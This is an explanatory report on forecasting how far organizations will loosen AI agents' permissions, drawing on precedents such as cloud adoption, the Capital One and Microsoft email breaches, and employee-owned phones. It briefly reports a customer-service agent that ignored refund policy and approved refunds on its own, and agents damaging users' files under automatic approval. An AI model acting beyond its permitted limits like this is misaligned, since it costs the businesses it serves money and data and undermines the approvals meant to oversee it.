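# Forecasting how much autonomy organizations will give AI agents

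## What it means to loosen an agent's permissions, and how past cases can forecast it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems, such as running commands, sending messages and changing records. Organizations are letting agents reach more of their systems and act with fewer human approvals. Agents are so new that it is hard to judge from them alone how far this will go, but forecasters can start with similar disputes over earlier technologies. Security staff once objected to cloud computing, employees' own phones, online software and workplace chatbots. Organizations ended up accepting all four, though they also took some permissions back after things went wrong.

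### A refund agent and its permissions

An agent that handles refunds for an online store might read a customer's message that a kettle arrived broken, look up the order, check it against the refund policy and send the money back. At the start of December 2026, Amazon Web Services added refund processing to the agents it sells for customer-service departments, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* separates tools that only fetch data, such as a database query, from tools that act, such as one that updates a customer's record. The same language model can use either kind, so an outsider who knows which model a store uses still knows little about what the store lets it do.

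The store can loosen this agent's permissions in three ways. It can widen *access*, meaning the systems and data the agent can reach. The agent might start with the order database, then gain the payment system, then the warehouse and customers' saved cards. The store can also require fewer *approvals*, meaning a person's consent to a particular action before it happens. An employee might confirm every refund at first, later only those above $100, and eventually none. Or the store can let the agent work unattended for longer. An agent that runs all weekend with nobody watching has more autonomy than one whose queue an employee monitors, even if both have the same access and the same $100 rule.

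*Autonomy* is how much an agent may do without approval, and for how long. An agent's *permissions* are the access and autonomy that a policy or software setting allows it.

The three dimensions compound. An agent that can issue $20 refunds without approval could cost a company $200,000 by issuing ten thousand of them over a weekend. Digital Today reported that Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity vice president at IBM, described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes that a company authorize an agent's whole "operating envelope" at once. The envelope lists the accounts, data and tools in scope, the approvals the agent needs, its limits and the date its mandate expires. The people who sign it must consider the total exposure as well as each action.

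Organizations don't automatically loosen an agent's permissions when it becomes more capable. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the oil company ExxonMobil, rates what an agent can do and what it may do on separate scales. It describes two working systems that the company permits to operate only at one level below their ability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could do the whole job alone, but a person approves the consequential steps because a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who face some 20,000 field reports a year. It only advises, because nobody can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well. Better models raise the ceiling on permissions, but a forecaster also has to consider whether someone will decide to loosen them.

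The research firm Gartner (2026) published a simpler scale in May, with four levels. The last column applies it to the refund agent.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read defined data and show the result to the person who asked | Use the information | Summarizes the customer's order history |
| 2. Advise | Read data, then draft or recommend | Review every output and carry out the action themselves | Recommends a refund, which an employee issues |
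| 3. Act with approval | Write data, send messages, change settings | Approve every action beforehand | Issues the refund after an employee agrees |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act alone within set limits | Review exceptions, logs and overall results | Issues refunds alone; a manager reads the log |

The scale is useful shorthand, but it mostly tracks approvals. It doesn't include how many hours an agent runs alone, and above level 2 it doesn't specify what the agent can access. Gartner itself warns that companies fail when they confuse an agent's ability to act with the scope of its access.

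The gap between levels 3 and 4 is also wide, and sensible arrangements tend to fall within it. OpenAI advises builders to have a person handle risky decisions such as large refunds, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Releases Practical Guide to Building LLM Agents for Real-World Workflows*. A store that follows this advice would have one agent operating at level 4 for small refunds and level 3 for large ones. Cuneo and colleagues handle such cases by classifying each action separately. Their fictional banking assistant can look up a bill without approval but needs approval for every payment. Each approval covers the exact payee and amount, so changing the payee requires a new one. An organization's claim that it runs level 4 agents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which actions it means.

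### Why policy and practice differ

Suppose the store requires an employee to approve every refund. By the third week, the employee has clicked "yes" two thousand times, almost every request has been fine, and the clicking has become a reflex. The agent is still officially at level 3, but in effect it is close to level 4. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) defines this *approval fatigue* as users who face repeated prompts no longer paying close attention to what they are approving.

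Much of the evidence comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a fifth said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the last figure is too low because it is self-reported. They also cite a finding that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests may deserve approval. A more worrying result comes from an experiment by Yan, summarized by Salerno and colleagues, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond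 the agent's remit.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, typically to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the 290, including some of those 80, the approval prompt didn't help. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

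Users can also be stricter in practice than the rules require. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents would never give an agent access to sensitive data and 22.4% refuse blanket permission, regardless of what their tools allow. Users can still monitor an agent when they approve its actions automatically. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt the agent more often.

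Official rules that are too tight create a different gap between policy and practice. *Shadow IT* is technology that staff use for work without the organization's consent. Gartner expects that when a company over-restricts simple agents, employees will build their own without telling it. A survey of written policies would still count that company as strict. Forecasters therefore need to measure both what the policy and software settings allow and what people do, including how many requests they approve unread and how long they let an agent run unattended.

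*Least privilege* is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Under this rule, the refund agent can read orders and return money but cannot open the payroll. An agent may enter another system with an *access token*, a credential that lets one program act in another on a user's behalf without the user's password. In that case, applying least privilege means limiting what the token permits. A *sandbox* is a closed environment that limits what a program can reach, such as a copy of the store's systems with no real money behind it.

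Sandboxes make loosening harder to measure. In the same survey of practitioners, 82.2% were more willing to grant permission inside a controlled environment, and some interviewees said they paid less attention there, which may be reasonable. If an organization requires fewer approvals but also restricts what the agent can access, anyone who counts only approvals will record a loosening even though the possible damage has shrunk.

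### Forecasting from past cases

The method for using precedents comes from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a publisher predicting how well a novel will sell, the plot and author are singular information, while sales figures for novels in general are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely heavily on singular information even when it is scanty and distributional information is available.

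*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story of Kahneman's that shows the difference. Members of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from that stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The expert had already known this but had still given an estimate in line with everyone else's. The team finished after eight years.

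*Reference class forecasting* turns the expert's second answer into a procedure. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to base a forecast on. The forecaster chooses the class, works out the distribution of its outcomes, and places the present case within that distribution. Kahneman and Tversky added a rule for how far a forecaster may trust a hunch that the present case is special:

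forecast = class average + r × (hunch − class average)

Here r runs from 0, when such hunches have no predictive value, to 1, when they are always right. Suppose books of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor expects a new one to sell 12,000. The editor correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, so r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

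People also tend to make the range around a forecast too narrow. When they gave ranges that they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. Knowing the details of a particular case narrows the proper range less than one might expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class, where r is the correlation between predictions based on those details and actual outcomes. With an r of 0.4, it is still 92% as wide.

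Flyvbjerg applied the method to British transport projects. For roads, the class was 172 completed projects, and the outcome was how far each had overrun its budget. A planner who accepts a 50% chance of an overrun adds 15% to the estimate. A planner who wants the risk below 20% adds 32%, which raises a £100 million estimate to £132 million. Planners may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did.

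According to McKinsey Quarterly, a reference class may hold five cases or 500, and the usable number for AI agents' permissions is near the bottom of that range. The cases include four technologies that organizations came to accept and three permissions that they or their regulators withdrew: unfiltered market access, which let traders send orders to an exchange without a broker's checks; free use of USB drives; and macros, the small programs that run inside Office documents.

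USB drives and cloud computing may be better precedents for agents than earlier AI products, because in each case some people in the organization wanted a permission that security staff thought dangerous. Dan Lovallo and Kahneman addressed this sort of choice in a 2003 article that Collins quotes at length in *The outside view*. A manager planning a chemical plant with a new process will instinctively compare it with plants that make the same chemical, but may do better to look at plants that made other chemicals with new processes. It also helps to rephrase the question, as Kahneman and Tversky recommended for novel products. There is no precedent for how much autonomy agents will have in 2028, but there are several for whether a permission survives when security staff oppose it, and with what conditions attached.

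The weaknesses are serious. These cases come to mind because their endings are well known, while a permission that organizations refused and never granted leaves little trace. The share that survived is therefore not a base rate. Collins also cites research on private-equity decisions in which using a proper reference class worked better than using a few familiar analogies, and these seven cases are uncomfortably close to the latter. An agent that chooses its own next step may also have no precedent, and Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies and that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes.

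Given these objections, past cases provide only a starting point for a forecast. But someone who thinks agents will fare differently from cloud computing still has to name the difference and show why it should change the outcome.

### Reversals, and five questions for each case

"Reversed" can mean three things, and a forecast that mixes them up is of little use. In a *withdrawal*, the permission ends for good, as when the store stops letting the agent issue refunds and gives the job back to employees. With an *added condition*, the agent keeps the permission under new limits, such as sending refunds above $100 to a person. In a *pause*, the permission stops for a time and returns, as when the store switches the agent off after a run of wrong refunds, repairs it, and switches it back on two weeks later.

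Published figures often combine pauses, added conditions and withdrawals. Stacker's *Why 74% of AI customer service chatbots are pulled offline after launch* reports a survey by Sinch, a company that sells communications software. Of the firms that had put AI agents into customer communications, 74% had shut them down or rolled them back. That figure may include pauses, since the same article describes chatbots that went offline and then restarted. Gartner's prediction that 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027 also combines an added condition (demote) with a withdrawal (decommission).

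Five questions make the past cases comparable with one another and with agents:

1. What was the objection?
2. What pushed against it?
3. On what terms did the two sides settle?
4. Which incidents followed?
5. What did organizations reverse, and was it a withdrawal, an added condition or a pause?

The third question is easy to skip because "security staff gave in" is a simpler explanation than a list of conditions. The fourth is the hardest to answer honestly. Cuneo and colleagues point out that an absence of incidents is informative only where someone could have detected the failures. For example, a refund agent that overpays every customer by 3% may go years without a recorded incident.

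## Cloud computing: security worries stayed, but stopped blocking adoption

A firm that moves to the cloud stops running programs on its own servers and rents computing power from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. In the *public* cloud, many customers share the provider's data centers and reach them over the internet. Security staff objected early and loudly, but firms moved anyway. The objections mostly persisted, though the usual short explanation for the move is that they faded.

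Before a firm moves to the cloud, its own staff decide who can enter the server room, which logs to keep and when to unplug a machine. Afterwards the provider's employees look after the hardware, and the customer has to trust them to keep intruders out, notice when they have failed and admit it. One break-in at the provider can also expose thousands of organizations at once. The US Justice Department, which holds court and law-enforcement records, allowed only US citizens to maintain its systems unless it granted a waiver, and ProPublica reports that some officials were nervous about who would be able to see the data.

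### What surveys found from 2009 to 2025

In the third quarter of 2009, the research firm Forrester surveyed more than 2,200 technology decision-makers in the US, Canada, Britain, France and Germany. Security and privacy concerns were the top reason for not using cloud computing, at 49% for large enterprises and 51% for smaller firms. Forrester's blog post *VOTE* described this as "fully half of organizations". But Forrester's press release, *Security Concerns Hinder Cloud Computing Adoption*, presents the figures as reasons for not being *interested* in renting virtual servers, so Forrester may have asked only uninterested firms. If 60% of large enterprises were uninterested, for example, the 49% would amount to 29% of all large enterprises. Only 3% of large enterprises and 4% of smaller firms were already renting virtual servers.

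A year later ISACA, an association for people who audit IT systems and manage their risks, surveyed 1,809 of its US members. Nearly half thought the risks of the cloud outweighed the benefits, according to Security Today's *Survey*, and only 10% said their organization planned to use it for critical services. Yet only 26% said theirs planned to avoid it completely, which suggests that many were ready to try it for less critical services.

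In 2014 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked firms that already paid for cloud services what kept them from using more. The risk of a security breach was the main factor, cited by 39% (Interoperable Europe, 2014). *Cloud security remains a barrier for CIOs across Europe* (Saran, 2014) gives 57% for large firms and 38% for small and medium-sized ones, yet large firms were twice as likely to use the public cloud (24% against 12%). Large firms have more to lose and employ security staff to worry about the risks, but those staff can probably also make a service safe enough to use.

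The Cloud Industry Forum, a British trade body, is one of the few researchers to have asked firms the same question twice. In its surveys of senior decision-makers, the share who counted data security among their biggest concerns rose from 61% to 70% in a year, and the share afraid of losing control of their systems rose from 24% to 40%, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud adoption hindered by concerns about security, privacy and lack of control*. The later survey had 250 respondents.

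Two surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, look at first like the moment when trust arrived. Coles (2015), in *CSA Survey*, reported that 73% of 212 IT and security professionals said the security of data was holding cloud projects back. Thirteen months later, Coles (2016), in *Five Surprising Truths from the Cloud Security Alliance’s Latest Survey*, reported that 64.9% of some 200 IT leaders considered cloud software at least as secure as software on their own premises. But a person could hold both views. In the 2016 survey, 67.8% still saw an obstacle in enforcing their own company's security policies in the cloud. They had come to trust the provider's locks and doubted their own ability to use them. (Coles worked for Skyhigh, which sold tools for this very problem.)

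Security was still a worry in 2017. *After 10 Years of Writing About Cloud Security, Concerns Haven’t Changed Much* (Poremba, 2017) cited a survey of over 1,900 cybersecurity professionals, of whom 57% worried about data loss and 49% about privacy. By 2023, cost had overtaken security as the most pressing cloud challenge in the annual surveys by Flexera, which sells software for managing technology spending. Cost stayed first in 2024, when 84% of respondents named it, as CFO Dive reported, and Flexera (2026) reported 85%. Security may have dropped to second place without organizations worrying about it any less. In a 2025 survey by the software company HashiCorp, 49% named keeping their security approach up to date as a top challenge in managing the cloud.

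Over the same years, cloud use nearly tripled. EUbusiness, citing Eurostat, reports that 17.8% of EU firms paid for cloud services in 2014 and 52.7% in 2025. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) puts the 2025 figure for large firms at 85%.

In these adoption figures, a firm that rents only an email service counts the same as a firm with no servers of its own, and email is the most common use. A survey by 451 Research, a technology research firm, gives a better idea of what organizations allowed in the cloud around 2020. Among organizations with more than 10,000 employees, 48% restricted the cloud to low-risk applications and 35% allowed it for anything. Only 24% of those with fewer than 250 employees had such restrictions. The largest organizations were therefore the most likely both to use the cloud and to limit what they put in it.

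Survey figures on security worries therefore don't measure resistance to adoption. Non-customers who worry about a breach stay out of the cloud, while worried customers buy monitoring software, encrypt their files and keep payroll on their own servers. Both groups give the same survey answer, and customers have more data at stake.

### How firms got past the objection

The main attraction was speed. A team that runs its own servers has to order, wait for and install each new one, while a cloud customer can rent one almost at once and return it when the work is done. In *Cloud repatriation is overstated* (2025), a survey by Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, 65% of 110 respondents named the ability to scale and adapt as a main benefit of moving applications to the cloud.

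Their reasons for moving when they did were more mundane. Of 108 respondents, 35% said that their hardware had reached the end of its life, 34% that top executives had told them to move, and 31% that the cloud was cheaper. The hardware's age matters because a firm can stay off the cloud at no extra cost only while its servers still work. After that, a security team that opposes the move is asking the firm to buy new ones.

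The Obama administration's 2011 "Cloud First" policy required federal agencies to use cloud tools whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed. In the Cloud Security Alliance's 2015 survey, 79% of IT professionals said they received requests from employees for new cloud applications every month, and 49% had felt pressure to approve one they thought didn't meet their company's security requirements.

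Pressure didn't answer the practical question of how a customer could check a provider. A bank can't inspect every AWS building, and AWS can't give every bank a tour. Outside audits got around this. For a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm examines a provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and the provider shows the report to customers. The US government set up its own scheme alongside Cloud First, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). As ProPublica describes the route that many products take, it has four steps:

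1. The provider hires an outside firm, which FedRAMP has approved, to assess the product.
2. An agency that wants the product does its own review and may start using it.
3. FedRAMP's staff examine the whole file and decide whether to authorize the product.
4. Other agencies rely on that authorization and skip the repeated reviews.

The provider pays its own assessor, and agencies can come to depend on a product before FedRAMP finishes reviewing it. Both happened with GCC High, a Microsoft suite for sensitive government data. The Justice Department deployed it in early 2020. FedRAMP's reviewers then asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypts data moving between servers, starting with email, but never received any that satisfied them. They stopped the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. A new team started again in 2024, reviewed two of the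 suite's many services, and reported that it lacked confidence in the suite's overall security.

FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because agencies across Washington already used it. Microsoft maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that its products meet federal requirements. ProPublica calls the decision highly unusual, so it's poor evidence of how FedRAMP ordinarily works. But it shows that a service can be authorized because agencies already use it, even though FedRAMP was meant to authorize services before agencies adopted them.

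Providers and customers also divided the work of security, which the industry calls *shared responsibility*. AWS says it handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" it. Microsoft's version, as 451 Research explains it, has three tiers. Microsoft secures the buildings, physical machines and networks, and the customer secures its data, devices and user accounts. Responsibility for what lies between, such as operating systems and network controls, depends on the service.

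This let security staff set rules for configuring the cloud and check that people followed them, instead of refusing to allow it. It also settled who took the blame. When Onlinevitalus left more than 700,000 applications for copies of birth certificates readable in AWS storage, press coverage held the company, as the AWS customer, responsible. 451 Research suggests that a few years earlier, reporters would have written about a "cloud data breach".

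### Capital One, 2019

Paige Thompson, a former AWS employee, stole the personal data of about 106 million people from Capital One, a large US bank that had committed itself to AWS more fully than its competitors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Thompson built a tool to find misconfigured AWS accounts and used it to download data from more than 30 organizations. At Capital One, Thompson used a misconfigured firewall to obtain an administrator's credentials and then downloaded credit-card applications. The stolen data included about 144,700 Social Security numbers, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

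The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million because the bank had failed to set up effective risk assessment before it moved major operations to the public cloud, and had been slow to correct the deficiencies (OCC, 2020). The OCC did not object to the move itself. It ordered the bank to form a compliance committee and report on its progress every quarter, and lifted the order in August 2022. Capital One also agreed to pay $190 million to settle a class action. By the definitions used for the refund agent, this was an added condition, and the regulator's part of it lasted two years.

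Five months after disclosing the theft, Capital One still had three data centers. *Capital One to Shut Down Its Last Three Data Centers Next Year* (Sverdlik, 2019) quotes an executive saying the bank was "completely all-in on the public cloud" and reports that it would close them in 2020, which it did. If the bank had regretted the move, it would have had a reason to keep the data centers, since they were its remaining way to return from the cloud. Still, Fortune (2019) had reasonably questioned whether the bank was too far into its migration to do anything but endorse the cloud, because running two systems side by side is expensive. A manager at Capital One later told SiliconANGLE (2020) that the bank had moved to offer customers real-time services that its outdated data centers couldn't support, and the theft didn't change that motive.

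The law firm Moore & Van Allen, writing about the settlement, observed that most other financial institutions had been more cautious than this bank about moving critical applications and customer data to the cloud.

### Microsoft-hosted government email, 2023

Thompson exploited a customer's mistake. The 2023 theft of US government email was much closer to what the early objectors had feared, because the provider was at fault and customers could have done little to prevent it.

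Hackers with links to the Chinese government had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's email service accepts any login token with a valid signature, so the hackers could use the key to forge tokens and log in without passwords. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for organizations' accounts too. The hackers broke into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary's, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These details come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacks.

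The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department had bought a premium license that included logs of who opened which mailbox, and its staff had written an alert based on those logs. The Commerce Department didn't have that license, so Microsoft had never collected the logs for it, and the department couldn't review them when Microsoft told it about the break-in.

The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. But it also wrote that cloud services had in some cases become as indispensable as electricity, and it assumed in all its remedies that customers would stay. It recommended that providers include basic logs at no extra charge. It urged the government to update FedRAMP, the program that had authorized the Microsoft service the hackers broke into, and to create a way to re-examine authorized products after serious incidents.

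The State Department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, told Reuters that the department had kept using Microsoft and also worked with other security vendors (Siddiqui, 2024). She said 95% of its systems now had basic protections such as multifactor authentication, up from 5% four years earlier, though much of that work must have begun before the theft. GCC High received its authorization 18 months after the break-in.

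The Justice Department's original worry proved justified too. ProPublica revealed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems, and Justice officials learned from its reporting that their own systems were among them. The outcome was still a new condition on the service. Microsoft stopped using China-based support for the Defense Department, though it declined to tell ProPublica whether engineers elsewhere outside the US would take over.

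The Justice Department also illustrates a less flattering reason for staying with the cloud. Once an organization has deployed a technology widely, removing it is expensive and technically hard, and the official who approved it has a stake in its success. In December 2023, six months after the email theft, the department's chief information officer sat on Microsoft's side of the table and criticized FedRAMP's review. It is hard to tell from outside how much organizations stay because they find the risk acceptable rather than because leaving is expensive and difficult.

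### Who moved back, and why

Some firms move applications from the public cloud back to their own or rented data centers, a practice called *repatriation*. Survey estimates of how often security is the reason depend heavily on which firms are included.

In late 2024, Uptime Institute found that 60% of 155 respondents had moved no production application back from the cloud in the previous year. It asked 61 of those who had moved something to give up to two reasons. *Cloud repatriation* (Posey, Thompson and Schweizer, 2021) examines reasons for moves in the coming year, using a 451 Research survey of more than 600 respondents from organizations with their own or rented data centers. *The Cloud Repatriation Shift* (OpenText, 2025) covers 201 managers, all from firms that had already moved something back or planned to. OpenText markets its products to such firms.

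| Survey | Security as a reason | Cost as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime Institute | 27% (11% after a breach, 16% without one) | 64% |
| Posey and colleagues | 23% | Cost predictability not in the top five |
| OpenText | 51% | 39% |

Uptime Institute's 27% amounts to about 17 firms. Most firms that move applications back from the public cloud remain cloud customers. Only a quarter of such firms in Uptime's sample had left the public cloud or significantly cut their use of it. OpenText reports that 14% of its respondents had pulled out entirely, but its survey excluded firms that were content to stay. Even among OpenText's respondents, 54% named security and compliance as a challenge of moving *back*.

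In the 451 Research survey, the most common reason for moving something back from the cloud, at 25%, was shadow IT, which these firms planned to retrieve. Such moves had also become less common, with 68% of such organizations having moved something back within a year in 2016 and 48% in 2021. In a separate survey of 162 cloud customers, only 6% had moved anything back in 2020.

Individual firms moved applications back out of the cloud over security, a few of them after a breach. None of these surveys identifies an industry or other class of customer that left for that reason, though the samples are too small to rule out a minor exception.

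National sovereignty is a separate motive for leaving the cloud, although surveys often combine it with security. A customer may trust a provider's defenses and still leave because a foreign government could demand the data or a new law requires it to stay in the country. In Uptime Institute's survey, 28% cited a change in law or compliance. A survey by Cloudian (2026), which sells storage for firms' own data centers, found that 75% of 212 IT decision-makers had moved at least some workloads out of the public cloud within two years. Cloudian attributed this to sovereignty rules, cost and AI. APMdigest noted that about 30% were still expanding their cloud use. Another APMdigest article, on Flexera's 2025 survey, reported that firms had moved 21% of their cloud workloads back, but that new cloud projects far outpaced these moves.

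Security concerns about the public cloud have returned for AI workloads. According to ITPro's *AI security and compliance concerns are driving a private cloud boom*, more than half of AI workloads in a survey by the network company GTT ran in private clouds or on firms' own premises. Better security was the leading reason, at 56%, compared with 35% for cost. Flexera (2026) found that 53% of organizations called security and compliance risk their top challenge in scaling up AI. In the same survey, the share using generative AI services in the public cloud rose from 50% to 58% in a year, the largest increase for any cloud service.

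## Employees' own phones and laptops: accepted within limits

Managers decided to move their firms to the cloud, but employees brought in smartphones on their own. After Apple released the iPhone in June 2007, people bought one and asked the IT department to connect it to their work email. The industry calls this *bring your own device*, or BYOD. Security staff mostly refused at first and began to give in around 2010. A few years later, some surveys showed more firms banning personal devices, but by then many employers were issuing much the same phones themselves.

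### IT refused, and executives brought their iPhones anyway

According to InformationWeek's *Gartner*, Gartner analyst Ken Dulaney didn't mind if someone at General Motors bought an iPhone for private use, but he saw a problem if that person wanted to connect it to corporate systems. He expected a "flood of requests" and offered to back IT managers who refused them. In December 2007 Forrester gave ten reasons for companies to keep the iPhone out, and Fortune (2007) noted that Apple could use them as a to-do list. For example, the phone couldn't receive business email the moment it arrived, and it couldn't run a company's own applications.

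Apple addressed much of the list. When it announced features for business users in March 2008, Gartner raised the iPhone from the lowest to the middle of its three levels of support (Elmer-DeWitt (2008), in *Gartner flips its iPhone bozo bit, gives IT the green light*). By August the phone supported complex passwords and had a "wipe" feature, and Dulaney called it acceptable if it was as secure as the other handsets a firm used (Mottl (2008), in *Gartner*).

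Some objections applied to any phone the company didn't own. A firm can decide what goes on its own laptops and demand them back, but an employee's phone holds customer lists next to holiday photos and leaves when the employee does. Phones also get lost. "People lose mobile devices far more often than you think," said Bob Sutor, a vice president at IBM (Taft, 2012, *IBM Bans Apple's Siri on Big Blue Networks for Security Reasons*). Gartner's April 2013 report *Bring Your Own Device* ranked leaks above malware as a problem, because phones and tablets routinely copy data between apps and into cloud storage.

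Many early iPhone owners were executives, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Bring-Your-Own-Device Dilemma*. IT departments might have held out longer if the owners had been junior employees. Tom Gillis, a security director at Cisco, described customers whose official policy was "no" until an executive announced that he was using his device anyway (ITPro's *Device security driven by ‘executive whims’*). Gillis complained that security teams then had to add protections, often without the money for them. At the software company SAP, both chief executives told the chief information officer in mid-2010 to find a way to allow personal devices, as the officer recalled in CIO Insight's *How Consumerization Is Changing IT*. Security teams at such companies could still argue about the conditions of use but could no longer keep the phones out.

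Bans were also hard to enforce. IBM's *The New Workplace Supporting Bring Your Own* warned in 2011 that employees might forward work email and documents to Gmail or Dropbox to open them on their phones, which would put company data on devices their employer didn't know about. IBM sold device-management software, so it had an interest in giving this warning, but it acted on the same reasoning with its own staff. Jeanette Horan, its chief information officer, told Channel Daily News that employees would have worked out how to support their own devices if IBM hadn't.

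Ojas Rege of MobileIron, which also sells such software, said in eWeek's *iPad, iPhone Challenge Management Orthodoxy* that IT departments said no in 2009, users forced the issue in 2010, and IT was planning ahead by 2011.

### What firms meant by "allowed"

*BYOD* (Bradley, Loucks and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey, conducted for Cisco, of 4,892 IT decision-makers at firms with at least 500 employees in nine countries. It found that 89% of IT departments allowed personal devices "in some form". That total comprises 18% that let the devices onto the network but gave no help with them, 49% that supported selected devices and 22% that supported all of them. The other 11% prohibited them. Policies differed widely between countries, with 51% of departments in France either prohibiting personal devices or offering only network access, compared with 18% in Brazil.

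Organizations that "supported" personal phones differed in how much access they gave them. CompTIA's *Trends in Enterprise Mobility*, a 2014 study by an American IT trade association, found that firms with some form of BYOD mostly allowed email. Fewer had rules about company data, and those rules were less likely to permit its use. Only 30% of all the firms surveyed had a formal mobile policy. IEEE Spectrum reported that in a survey by the security company Kaspersky, one in three organizations gave personal phones unrestricted access to company resources.

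Companies were less likely to officially allow employees' own laptops than their phones. Gartner found that 54% of enterprises had a program for personal tablets and 34% had one for smartphones, while 14% let employees casually use a second computer of their own. Yet Bradley and colleagues reported that employees owned 38% of the laptops in use at work. The two surveys covered different firms, but unapproved laptops probably explain some of the gap.

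### Remote wiping and the separate work area

The first technical answer was *device management*. An employee enrolls a phone with the company's management software, which lets administrators apply security settings centrally. If the employee loses the phone or resigns, an administrator erases it remotely. At IBM, 120,000 people used the company's network from mobile devices in 2012, and 80,000 of them supplied their own. They had to agree that IBM could wipe the device when they left.

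Remote wiping dealt with the lost phone but gave the employer power over everything else on it. When the state of Michigan prepared a pilot program, employees' top concern was that a remote wipe would destroy their family photos. Security staff had doubts too. *BYOD Security Issues Cause Headaches for Employees, IT Pros* (Eddy, 2015) describes a survey by the security firm Bitglass, which found that 40% of security administrators had chosen not to join the mobile programs they enforced on others.

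A better answer was to divide the phone. A *container* is a separate, encrypted work area in which the company's apps keep their data. Personal apps can't read what is inside, the company's apps can't read what is outside, and an administrator can erase the container and leave the photos alone. IBM hadn't yet used containers in 2012, but Gartner was recommending them a year later. (A container is roughly a sandbox in reverse: it protects what is inside from the device around it.)

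Containers changed what security staff had to control. David Willis, a Gartner analyst, argued that once firms admitted that people mix work and private use, they had to find a way to protect the data without locking down the whole device (Insurance-Canada.ca's *Half of employers will require workers to supply their own devices*). Cloud customers had made a similar adjustment when they stopped running their own servers.

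IBM also limited what the phones could do. In May 2012 Horan confirmed that the company had barred Siri, Apple's voice assistant, from its networks because Apple might store what employees said to it. Apple's license agreement said that the phone sent recordings to Apple. IBM also disallowed Dropbox and was already testing its own replacement. Employees could still use their own phones under these conditions, although press coverage presented this as a ban. Two years later IBM was managing more than 120,000 personal devices, including laptops, according to Tworek (2014).

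### The retreat of 2013 to 2015

In three successive years, CompTIA asked American firms which of three policies they followed. For 2013 and 2014, the figures in the last column are what remains after subtracting the other two columns from the total.

| Year | No personal devices | Company devices, plus some personal ones | Personal devices only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 34% | 58% | 8% |
| 2014 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
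| 2015 | 53% | 40% | 7% |

HIPAA Journal, which printed the three-year series, labeled the middle column "full BYOD", but CompTIA described the 58% in 2013 as firms with a mix of devices. A 19-point rise is too large to be sampling error with 400 respondents in 2014 and 375 in 2015.

Other surveys pointed the opposite way. Avasant's *More Companies Practice BYOD but Security a Concern* (2017) reported that the share of organizations allowing personal devices grew from 46% in 2015 to 50% in 2016 and 59% in 2017. Tenable's *BYOD and Mobile Security* summarized a 2016 survey in which the figure was 72%. Tenable sells security software, and the survey's respondents came from an online group for security professionals.

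The first two series may not conflict. In 2015, the one year they share, CompTIA's figures imply that 47% of firms allowed personal devices, almost the same as Avasant's 46%. The share could have fallen until 2015 and then recovered, but that is a guess, since the surveys asked different firms. A recovery also wouldn't have reached everyone. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 64% of micro businesses (those with fewer than ten employees) said they allowed access only through company-owned devices, up from 58% a year earlier.

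Firms also kept out fewer personal phones than their written bans suggest. In 2013 the polling company Harris Interactive found employees using their own devices for work data regardless of company policy (Eddy, 2013, *Personal Devices Used to Access Work Data, Regardless of Company Policy*). CompTIA said much the same about its own figures.

### Cost, law and convenience

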